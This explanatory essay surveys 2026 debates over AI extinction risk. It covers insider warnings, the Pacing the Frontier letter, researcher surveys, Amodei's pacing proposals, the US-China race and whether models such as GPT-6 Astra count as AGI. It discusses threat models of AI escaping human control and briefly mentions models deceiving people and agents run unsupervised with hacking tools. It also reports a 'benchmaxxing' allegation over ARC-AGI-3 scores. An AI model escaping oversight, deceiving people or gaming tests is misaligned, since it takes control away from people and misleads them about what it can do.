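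Hubinger's two estimates are consistent. If present models pose little risk, the chance of extinction within ten years is roughly the chance that superintelligence arrives in that time multiplied by the chance that it then kills everyone. Someone who gives even odds on its arrival must put the chance that it then kills everyone above 20 per cent to reach Hubinger's total of more than 10 per cent. If the chance of arrival is only 2 per cent, the total can't exceed 2 per cent, even for someone who accepts everything MIRI says about control. Much of the disagreement between Hubinger and LeCun could therefore be about timing.

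Other insiders agreed with Coxon. Joe Benton, another Anthropic safety researcher, called his account "broadly accurate". Alexander Turner, who used to work at Google DeepMind and whose theorem on power-seeking came up earlier, said Coxon was right. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on how to supervise systems whose work people can't easily check, wrote that more senior employees are generally more concerned, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

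### From the pause letter to *Pacing the Frontier*

The complaint dates back to at least March 2023, when Marcus signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks. The signatories described an out-of-control race and asked laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months, but the laboratories did not. Hinton left Google that May so that he could speak freely.

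A year later, similar complaints came from inside OpenAI. Jan Leike resigned in May 2024, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, left the same month amid disputes over safety. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that about 6 million people saw Leike's post, while Coxon's drew over 100 million views within days. Lichtenberg suggests that growing anger about data centres had made people more receptive, so the larger number doesn't make Coxon's claim more credible than Leike's. The Hill reports that, also in 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic protested that confidentiality agreements kept them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies.

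By July 2026, leaders of the companies were signing a letter of their own. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) opened with 1,171 signatures and soon had more than 1,200, including those of Amodei, OpenAI's Pachocki, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Leike, who had moved to Anthropic. The signatories write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that there is a real risk that capabilities will advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They add that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing AI development.

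The signatories admit fairly little in the letter. They do not ask for a pause, estimate the odds of a disaster or call anyone reckless. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The signatories disagree with one another. In a comment on the letter, Leo Gao of OpenAI describes a "deadly race" that people must coordinate to slow if they are to survive. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked response, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

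People who run competing laboratories signed the letter, which states the premise about rivals. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, explains that no company wants to be the first to hold back because every week it does so, a rival can release a better model and win customers, investors and researchers.

SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of human extinction at about a half. He also says that the companies could stop on their own and that they overstate how far this is purely a coordination problem. If he is right, the rivalry that drives the companies does not excuse their conduct.

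### Who has agreed to the risk?

No laboratory can ask eight billion people for their consent. In a newspaper column on Coxon's resignation, Sharma and Monalisa ask why companies that compete for capital and strategic advantage largely decide the pace of AI development, when those companies themselves believe the consequences could affect all of civilisation. They point out that voters can remove a government and challenge a law but have little or no influence over what happens inside an AI company.

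Polls suggest that many Americans would refuse to consent to superintelligence if asked. In October 2025, YouGov asked 1,770 American adults how likely AI was to destroy humanity, and 53 per cent answered "somewhat" or "very" likely, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). About two thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast, according to 80,000 Hours. More than 50,000 people signed a Future of Life Institute letter calling for a moratorium on superintelligence, according to Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. In the YouGov poll, though, 85 per cent of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. This suggests that many people want the products even though they fear where the technology is going, but it doesn't amount to consent to superintelligence.

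The consent premise is too demanding if it requires every individual's consent. Nobody individually consents to the risks of air traffic or a chemical plant, and societies accept those risks because public authorities set limits and answer to voters. A more defensible version is that no accountable public authority has decided this risk is worth taking. A defender of the companies could reply that the elected US government has chosen to win the race with China and to rely on voluntary testing. But it could make that choice only for Americans, and the danger would also affect people in other countries.

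### How worried are AI researchers?

The best-known figures come from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed researchers who have published at leading AI venues four times since 2016. Its general question is how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In 2023 the median answer was 5 per cent and the mean 16.2 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). AI Impacts carried out the latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. The median was 10 per cent and the mean 18.3 per cent, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

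The median doubled from 5 to 10 per cent, while the mean barely moved. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a fairly small shift in opinion can have this effect. The answers also varied very widely, with a quarter of the respondents giving 1 per cent or less and another quarter giving 25 per cent or more. But about half gave at least 10 per cent, a risk few people would accept from any other technology, so Hanania goes a little too far in concluding from this spread, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, that the field can't agree on anything.

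The question's wording also makes the answers hard to interpret. It covers permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, so a respondent who expects machines to run the world while humans live on comfortably could give a high number. When Scher cited the survey on TVW, he described the median as a 10 per cent chance that the technology "kills us all", which leaves out disempowerment. Small changes in phrasing can also change the answers. In the 2023 round, which *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes, AI Impacts asked some respondents only about disasters caused by a failure to control AI. Their median was 10 per cent, twice the figure for the general question, even though the general question includes more ways for things to go wrong.

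The sample may not be representative. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses in the latest round and received 2,052 responses, or about 10 per cent. Worried researchers may have been more likely to respond. AI Impacts thinks that staff at the frontier companies are under-represented because those companies now publish less, and this may push the figures the other way. Selection can have large effects. People at a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave a median of about 50 per cent when they answered a similar question before the discussion.

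Publishing papers on machine learning doesn't make someone an expert on its dangers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) finds that many AI experts have had limited exposure to the core concepts of AI safety. The surveys are better evidence that serious concern is common well beyond the frontier companies than they are for any particular estimate of the risk.

Asking researchers what they want done avoids some of these difficulties. In a newer survey, more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier development (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*).

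### Numbers without a scientific basis

Many critics object that nobody can know such odds. Insurers can estimate the chance of a house fire from the records of millions of houses, but nobody has ever built a superintelligence, so individual estimates differ. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, says 99.99 per cent, while LeCun says that any figure is a wild guess but that such a disaster is far less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Hinton agrees that people who give these numbers are just reporting a "gut feeling", though he usually gives 10 to 20 per cent himself.

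Without data, though, nobody can say that the risk is small either, and the case doesn't depend on an exact figure. A 10 per cent chance of killing eight billion people averages out to 800 million deaths. If the insiders overestimate the danger a hundredfold, the average is still 8 million. Axios compares their warnings to Boeing's head of safety announcing before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe.

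Anyone could use this arithmetic to demand that the world stop for an invented catastrophe with a tiny probability, so there has to be an independent reason to take the danger seriously. Here that reason is the argument about why control might fail, and the percentages add very little to it. They matter more as evidence of what the builders believe. A researcher who thinks there is a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone, and continues, is aware of a risk even if the estimate is poor. But if the fear had no basis at all, he would be mistaken rather than reckless.

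### Do the insiders convince each other?

Insiders might also be sincere but unreliable. Marcus thinks they have talked themselves into accepting a terrible gamble, and Jordan regards the superintelligence they fear as science fiction. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People*, the computer scientist Cal Newport suspects they hold what the writer Adam Becker calls a "technological salvation ideology". Newport says many people at these companies believe they are summoning a digital god that will either heal the world or destroy it.

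This could happen without anyone lying. People who expect superintelligence soon are more likely to apply to a company that is trying to build it, and then work alongside colleagues who expect it too. Lichtenberg describes an information cascade, in which people stop weighing their own evidence because so many others have already endorsed a view. If worried employees have persuaded one another, their agreement is weaker evidence than if each had reached the same view independently. Marks's remark about senior staff fits either account, since senior staff may know more or may just have spent longer in the culture.

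But a closed culture can't explain all the concern. Bengio is an academic, Hinton left Google over three years ago, and the AI Impacts respondents mostly work elsewhere. Insiders also see models before the public does, so they have evidence that outsiders lack. Some insiders are aware of the problem. In interviews that the nonprofit Palisade Research published after Coxon's resignation, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent or more and called his own figure absurdly high. His colleague Mary Phuong invited viewers to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her. Palisade says its interviewees are not a representative sample.

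Newport thinks Anthropic and OpenAI are behaving recklessly now, even though he doubts that agents built on language models could become superintelligent on their own. He objects specifically to agents that run unsupervised for days with hacking tools, a model whose guardrails have been removed, and few or no checks on their actions. He says the companies could stop working on such agents with almost no effect on their projected revenue. That is hard to verify, because training an agent to work for days on an attack may also help it finish long programming jobs. But his complaint concerns existing systems and harm that people could have foreseen, so someone who dismisses all talk of extinction can still agree with it.

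## The case for staying in the race

Amodei accepts much of the case against the laboratories, including that people could lose control of AI and that commercial competition makes this more likely. He defends his company's continued work on AI by arguing that a careful company does more good at the frontier than it would by leaving. President Trump and Jensen Huang also want development to continue, but for other reasons, and they don't share his fears.

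### A careful company at the frontier

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) says he thinks the chance of an AI disaster depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can look inside it and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejects the common view that the chance is fixed. His hope for a race to the top depends on developers being able to change the risk, because a company that does these things well and still makes money can push its rivals to do the same.

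Amodei gives hiring as an example. When candidates join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to explain why to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few such messages, the other companies almost always take more interest in the practice. A company that had left the field could not compete for those candidates.

Amodei also argues that safety research needs powerful models, writing in September that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of that time could not deceive anyone to a significant degree or act coherently in the world. Amodei compared working on their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, and said that researchers can learn a great deal about what can go wrong from today's models. That is a good reason for researchers to have access to today's models, but it doesn't show that they need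 next year's. As 80,000 Hours points out, companies could stop building more powerful models tomorrow and researchers could go on studying the existing ones. Amodei could answer that outsiders with a finished model can't easily find out how a change in its training would have altered it.

Amodei admits that the strategy has a drawback, since a leading company has more influence on its rivals but also speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi replies that Anthropic therefore makes its rivals race towards both safety and superintelligence. He considers this a poor trade-off because he thinks even Anthropic's precautions fall far short. He also notes Amodei's concession that a company in second place can still push the others to improve, though less strongly.

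Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two for alignment work "could greatly reduce the risk", which makes any speed-up caused by Anthropic look more harmful. Suppose, using invented numbers, that competition from Anthropic brings superintelligence forward by a year, and that its good example lowers the chance of disaster at that earlier date from 20 per cent to 15. Without Anthropic, there would be another year for research, and if that removed a third of the 20 per cent, the chance would be about 13. Slightly different numbers would favour Anthropic. Nobody has measured either effect, so Amodei claims too much when he says that Anthropic's record "validates the overall strategy".

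### Three steps and five principles

In his essay of 12 September, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down now. One was the July break-in. The other was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, lasting access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and its training methods. Banks sometimes have supervisors working alongside their staff in this way. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for anyone else.
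2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. They would need a waiver from antitrust law, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, at four levels that run from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause.

Altman answered the same day that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised evaluators the same access at OpenAI. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the full plan. Altman made a specific promise only about the first step, which a company can take without its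 rivals' agreement, and Musk named no policy.

Some critics distrust the call for pacing because it came from the industry. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that a commercial race to the bottom is dangerous but asks why the industry should police itself, especially at the suggestion of the man whose company is winning. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, says the call may be sincere but would also suit the leading laboratories.

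Part 2 partly answers Karpf, because in it Amodei asks for a law. As Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) sets out the proposals, frontier companies would have to:

1. assess the risks before they train an advanced model or use it internally;
2. submit models to independent tests, with the government able to block any it considers unsafe;
3. admit embedded evaluators;
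4. wait, possibly for 60 to 90 days, before using a powerful new model to develop its successors;
5. meet safety thresholds before they advance their models further.

Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. If each model helps build the next one faster, a compulsory wait sets a minimum length for each cycle and gives people time to study each model. Anthropic already makes new frontier models wait 14 days, with an exemption for safety work, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A 14-day wait would allow up to 26 generations of models a year, while a 90-day wait would allow up to four, so the voluntary version is much weaker than the one he wants Congress to impose on everyone.

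Anthropic has also delayed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and stopped general releases of new frontier models until it can better detect misuse. Six METR researchers have had nearly the same access as an employee since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. But thezvi says the laboratories have held back some of the access they promised, to protect their intellectual property.

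Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never discusses how to align the officials who would have the power to stop it. He also expects rules suited to companies with large legal teams to keep newcomers out. Representative Greg Casar of Texas thinks the plan is too weak and has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligence permanently. According to Punto Informatico, some law is more likely in the new Congress, which will have a Democratic majority, but Trump could veto it.

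### Reasons for not slowing down at all

Trump's best-known reason is national advantage. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he said in September. He also called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them, according to The New Indian Express. A country wins by building the most powerful AI only if it can control it, so anyone urging it to race must think either that loss of control is unlikely or that the other side's victory would be worse. Trump appears to think loss of control is unlikely.

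David Sacks, the government's former "AI czar", regards building data centres as essential to the American economy, according to a passage that Willison (2026) reproduced in June. Spending on AI does matter to the whole country. Martin cites a projection that capital expenditure on AI could make up as much as 2.5 per cent of American GDP next year.

Sacks also replied to Amodei's essay. In *ModelTalk*, Schneider, Lambert and Sun discussed his reply, including whether product liability is enough and how an 18-month pause would affect cancer cures. Product liability makes a company pay for the harm its products do, which works well for faulty brakes. But no company can pay more than it is worth, so the threat of a lawsuit is no greater for a catastrophe than for an accident just large enough to bankrupt the company, and nobody could sue after an extinction. Amodei wants to keep liability and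 add regulation, and thezvi agrees with him that liability alone can't ensure safety.

Huang dissented two days before Amodei's essay appeared (Parekh, 2026, *‘All Together Now’ in AI*), so he was not answering the three-step plan. He sees no chance of an AI doomsday, so for him, slowing down to prevent one has drawbacks and no benefit, whatever China does.

Delaying AI would do real harm, and Amodei feels this himself. His father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later, and Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If a year's delay puts off a cure by a year, people will die of the disease in that year who could have been saved. Suppose, to be generous to the opponents of delay, that waiting a year leads to 40 million deaths, or half a per cent of eight billion people. On average, the delay would still save lives if it lowered the chance of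 everyone dying by more than half a percentage point. Hubinger, who puts that chance above 10 per cent, could easily think a year of safety work worthwhile, but Huang could not.

Slowing the development of new models would also mean giving up less than many people assume, because the present ones could stay in use. 80,000 Hours thinks today's models alone could transform science and medicine.

### If one company stopped

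People who accept that AI is dangerous but stay in the race usually say that others would continue if they stopped. This is a good reason only if the others are close behind and at least as likely to cause a disaster.

The leading AI companies do seem to be close to one another. In the second essay, Amodei estimates that the top American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, Freedom Bunker reports. He used these figures to show how much Anthropic was giving up by waiting six weeks, so he had some reason to make the gaps look small. But Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, which suggests that a space Anthropic left would soon be filled.

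If Anthropic closed, its replacement would almost certainly be American. Fear of authoritarian states is a reason to keep the American industry going, but it can't justify any particular company's place in it. To justify its place, Anthropic needs to be more careful than OpenAI and Google, or to make them more careful.

If one company left the race, the field would probably slow a little. Most of the company's resources would stay in use. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* reports that xAI could not make use of its data centre Colossus 1 and handed it to Anthropic. Other companies would presumably take on Anthropic's computers and researchers just as easily. But the remaining companies would be under less pressure. According to the passage that Willison reproduced, a company earns back much of the cost of a frontier model in the few months before competitors catch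 up, so every week of delay is expensive. With one fewer competitor close behind, those months might last longer. The effect could be considerable if Alberto is right that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the frontier, because each would lose its main rival if the other left.

A company could also pause without leaving the race. In an example from 80,000 Hours, OpenAI stops for a month. At present, its competitors would get about a month ahead. But if Anthropic had AI systems that could do all of its research, thousands of copies working around the clock might do several months' work in that month, and the gap would keep growing. If so, the more of the research AI does, the further behind a company would fall by pausing alone, which is a reason to agree on limits before AI takes over the research. For now, Anthropic evidently thinks it can pause for six weeks without falling too far behind.

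Every rival can reason the same way, which is how the companies end up in the prisoner's dilemma that Martin describes. Each may also believe that it is the most careful, though at most one can be right. Even if the reasoning is sound for each company, given what the others do, each is still to blame for its part, just as a getaway driver is responsible for his part in a robbery even if the gang had another driver waiting.

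### How much time the American lead allows

Because he worries about China, Amodei thinks the United States can slow down only so far. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes the September essay, which concludes that democracies can slow down only by the size of their lead. Amodei agrees with the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, that a Chinese lead would be gravely dangerous. He expects Chinese projects to take alignment risks that American companies try to prevent. If those risks did not materialize, he thinks China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

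By his own figures, this allows a slowdown of 6 to 12 months, but he hopes for "an extra year or two". He therefore needs either a longer lead or China's agreement to slow down too. To lengthen the lead, he wants to restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, protect models better against theft and prevent unauthorised distillation (training a model on another model's outputs). The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists these measures.

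The New Indian Express sees a tension between asking the United States to slow down and asking it to widen its lead. The two aims are compatible in terms of time, since a longer lead leaves more of it to spend on safety. But chip controls may make China less willing to agree to anything. Alberto reports that the Global Times, a Chinese newspaper, has already called Amodei's plan an attempt to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony".

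How long the lead would last also depends on why Chinese models are so close. If Chinese companies keep up largely by distilling American models, an American slowdown would slow them too, because they would have less to copy. thezvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei does, particularly if China had to advance the frontier on its own. But in early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled the best American ones, reportedly trained with a fraction of the computing power. Nathan Lambert argues in *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier, in which case a government would struggle to match a slowdown to its lead.

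Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he asks what it would be leading in. One country could have the best model while the other had more AI at work in its factories and hospitals. In his view, a lead matters when one side can do something the other can't counter, such as disabling the other's weapons through a cyberattack. He also accuses Amodei of inconsistency for fearing that AI will escape human control while assuming that Chinese AI would obey Beijing. That seems unfair, since the passage he quotes covers both possibilities. His warning about a very large American lead is more serious. He cites a 2025 FP Analytics report, which warned that Beijing might act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI development if it thought American companies were close to AGI.

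### An offer to slow down together

A company can offer to slow down if its rivals do, and to let inspectors check. If the rivals refuse, it carries on as before and has lost nothing. So the claim that others would go on is an argument against one company stopping alone, but not against a conditional offer. Employees of the leading Western companies have asked for something similar in *Pacing the Frontier*, which about 1,337 people had signed when Clark described it in his newsletter. Amodei's second and third steps also depend on other companies and governments joining in.

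Amodei has not made clear whether he would welcome a full pause if everybody took part. The writer Scott Alexander has asked him to say, and thezvi has repeated the request. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build AI first. A pause that included those states would meet that objection, but his other reasons, the benefits of AI and his belief that companies can build it safely, would still count against it. Yet a full pause is the highest of the four levels of agreement with China that he proposed in September, so he may regard it as a last resort.

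A conditional offer is worth little if nobody can check that the others are complying. Embedded evaluators could check companies, but checking states is harder. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, because nobody could detect underground tests from a distance. Amodei's model for an international speed limit on recursive self-improvement is SALT, the American and Soviet agreements that capped missiles. Satellites can count missiles, as The New Indian Express points out, but a data centre training its own successor looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. The United States and China have so far taken a smaller step, a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which doesn't require either country to inspect the other's data centres.

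## Do existing systems count as AGI?

Whether Brockman is right that AGI has arrived depends on the definition. Some people ask whether a system can do most paid work. Others grade systems by level, compare each of their mental abilities with a person's, or measure how quickly they learn something new. GPT-6 Astra, the model Brockman was talking about, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, each pass some of these tests and fail others.

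### Most paid work

OpenAI's Charter sets an economic standard for AGI. In *Do we already have AGI?* (April 2026), Todd restated it in practical terms as an AI that employers would rather hire than a person for almost any job. He thought it obvious that no system had met that standard.

Read literally, the Charter covers nursing, cooking and roofing as well as office work, and a model that has to pause for seconds between robot movements can do very little of the physical work. A more generous reading counts only work that people do at a computer. According to OpenAI figures reported by Live Science, GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, which tests whether an agent can complete a business task across several applications. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis found that Astra ranked well below where its predecessor had stood on GDPval-AA v2, a set of workplace tasks from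 44 occupations. Astra also did worse than its predecessor at customer support and at reasoning across long documents.

GPT-6.2 Astra is better at this kind of work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that it scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work, at less than a third of the cost. It gained 6.2 percentage points on the company's internal GDPval v2, which uses long projects from consulting, finance and design. On a set of legal assignments, its pass rate was more than double that of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. But these figures all compare one model with another, so they don't show whether GPT-6.2 Astra does the work as well as a competent professional.

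Operating a computer is no longer the obstacle it was. GPT-6 Astra improved on its predecessor's OSWorld score, and GPT-6.2 Sol, the cheaper model that OpenAI released alongside GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 82 per cent on a test of web browsing, according to thezvi. But browsing the web is only a small part of most jobs. The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published in October 2025, tests something closer to the Charter's standard by giving agents projects that clients had paid freelancers to do. The best agent then completed 2.5 per cent of them acceptably. Models have improved so much since that the figure is a poor guide to Astra, but it shows that agents can score well on tidy tasks and still rarely produce finished work that somebody would pay for.

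Astra therefore doesn't meet OpenAI's own definition, even on the generous reading.

### Levels in place of a line

In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed grading systems on two dimensions. One is performance, or how well a system does a task compared with people, and the other is generality, or how wide a range of tasks it can do that well. The lowest grade of AGI is "Emerging", for a system about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) lists the grades above it:

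- "Competent", at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks
- "Expert", at the 90th percentile
- "Virtuoso", at the 99th percentile
- "Superhuman", better than every human

Systems are compared with skilled people, so a translation program has to match a working translator rather than an average person, who may not know any Portuguese. A system can also earn a high grade for a narrow skill. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, is a "Virtuoso Narrow AI". Morris and colleagues grade a system on its results, regardless of how it produces them, and don't require it to have a body, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026). LeCun's objections to how language models work therefore don't directly affect Astra's grade.

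The systems of about 2024 counted as Emerging AGI, so Astra surely does too. It is much harder to say whether it is Competent. In April, Todd listed several things the best models still did worse than almost anybody, such as managing a project that lasts more than a couple of days, finding their way around visually, or running a vending machine while someone tries to scam them. Some of his evidence is already out of date. He wrote that frontier models couldn't beat a children's Pokémon game, but by July GPT-5.6 Sol had beaten Pokémon FireRed from screen images alone, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). However, Pokémon is a much more clearly defined task than Todd's other example, organising a contractor to decorate a bathroom.

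Morris and colleagues defined grades but did not provide a test for assigning them. Two assessors with different lists of tasks could reasonably give Astra different grades, and neither could prove the other wrong. The scheme also has only two levels of breadth, narrow and general. *Defining AI Agents* notes that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel have proposed five.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, divides cognition into ten faculties, including perception, learning, memory, reasoning and social cognition. Evaluators would give a system private tasks for each faculty, give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, and calculate what share of the sample the system beats. Each faculty would be reported separately, so a system that beat 80 per cent of people at reasoning but only 20 per cent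 at social cognition would show a serious weakness that an average could conceal.

This is an easier standard to meet than the one in *Levels of AGI*, since most adults are not skilled at most tasks. But Astra has no profile yet. Burnell and colleagues show profiles only for hypothetical systems, and they say that good tests are largely missing for metacognition (knowing what one knows), attention, learning and social cognition. Some of people's most common complaints about today's models are in these areas.

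### Ten abilities at ten points each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and scores real models against that standard. Its unusually mixed group of authors includes both Bengio and Marcus. They took their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from about a century of intelligence tests and which underlies most of the tests in clinical use. Each of the ten abilities is worth 10 points, and a score of 100 means AGI.

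| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

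The total score more than doubled in two years, but the score for storing memories stayed at zero. OpenAI fixes a model's parameters before releasing it, so conversations don't change them. A new employee who struggles with a filing system in March will know it by June, but a model starts each conversation with no memory of earlier ones unless the software around it supplies a record.

Adding up the ten scores hides how much memory storage matters. A model with full marks for everything else and no ability to store memories would score 90, but it would get zero if the scores were multiplied together, as in a geometric mean. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether anybody would call a system generally intelligent if it could retain nothing from one session to the next, and *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) also criticises the simple average. Hendrycks and colleagues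 themselves say that a system with 90 points and no memory storage would suffer from a kind of amnesia, and they recommend reporting the whole profile. The equal weights are also a choice, and someone who cares little about rhythm or reaction time could defend different ones.

The project website of Hendrycks and colleagues shows scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5, which are both well behind Astra. Astra would presumably gain points for reasoning and vision. Whether it would gain any for storing memories depends on what counts as part of the system. Developers let models keep notes, search old files and work with very long texts. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" because they use one ability to make up for the lack of another, and would want the model itself to change with experience. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including any built-in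 tools, because companies often don't disclose how the parts fit together and customers use the whole system anyway. They admit that this has an awkward consequence, since it is a little like deciding that a person becomes more intelligent when you hand them a calculator.

That disagreement also explains most of the confusion over Astra's best-known score.

### Learning an unfamiliar game

François Chollet, the AI researcher behind the ARC-AGI tests, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that most benchmarks measure skill rather than intelligence, which he defines as how efficiently a system picks up new skills. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises his argument that enough training data can give a system a skill without making it able to reason about anything else. A chess program that has played a hundred million games may be unbeatable, but that is little evidence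 of how well it would cope with a new game. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, accordingly defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

The ARC Prize Foundation's first two tests, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, were puzzles with coloured grids, and developers eventually beat them. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) suggests that models had seen many similar puzzles in training. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3, it sent grids of numbers without mentioning colours, but the model's reasoning used the test's own colour code, with 3 for green and 6 for magenta.

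ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small games. The foundation published 25 of them and kept the rest private. It made the private games harder and deliberately unlike the public ones. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody even tells the player what counts as winning. Each game starts with an easy level that shows how the game works, and later levels require the player to combine what they have learned.

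The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with a human baseline:

level score = (human actions ÷ player's actions)²

Someone who takes 20 actions where the baseline is 10 gets 25 per cent for the level, and someone who takes 100 gets 1 per cent. Because the ratio is squared, trial and error lowers the score sharply. Later levels also count for more, so a player who completes only the first three levels of a five-level game can score at most 40 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 0.5 per cent, in the foundation's table at release in March 2026.

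### 62.7 or 99.9 per cent

Less than six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on one of the private sets with one harness and 99.9 per cent on the same games with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

Under the Standard harness, the model is shown the screen and returns its next action, along with any notes to be kept. Before answering, it also produces private reasoning, often much longer than the answer. The harness discards this reasoning after every move, so the model has to rely on its notes to continue its earlier thinking. OpenAI investigated the official harness in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol had done badly, and found that it also dropped the oldest part of the record once the record passed 175,000 characters.

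The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features that the model's developer built for it. With OpenAI's models, the harness keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next. When the record gets too long, the harness replaces it with a summary, a process OpenAI calls compaction. OpenAI uses both features in ChatGPT and in its programming tool, Codex.

ARC Prize ran Astra at six settings for how much it reasons before acting, and the results show how much depended on memory:

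| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra hardly needed to deliberate when its memory was intact. Without its memory, more deliberation mostly helped, although a little was worse than none. This may be because a model with private reasoning switched off reasons in its visible reply, which the harness keeps. The adapter was also faster and cheaper, since the model didn't have to work out the game again at every move.

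Live Science reported that an early draft of OpenAI's announcement gave the score as 98.6 per cent, and that two Stanford doctoral researchers saw the company's shifting figures as a sign of "benchmaxxing", or rerunning tests under slightly different conditions to get the highest score. The table shows that the draft and published figures are both real results at different settings. OpenAI did publicise the best of the six results, but the worst was only about three points lower.

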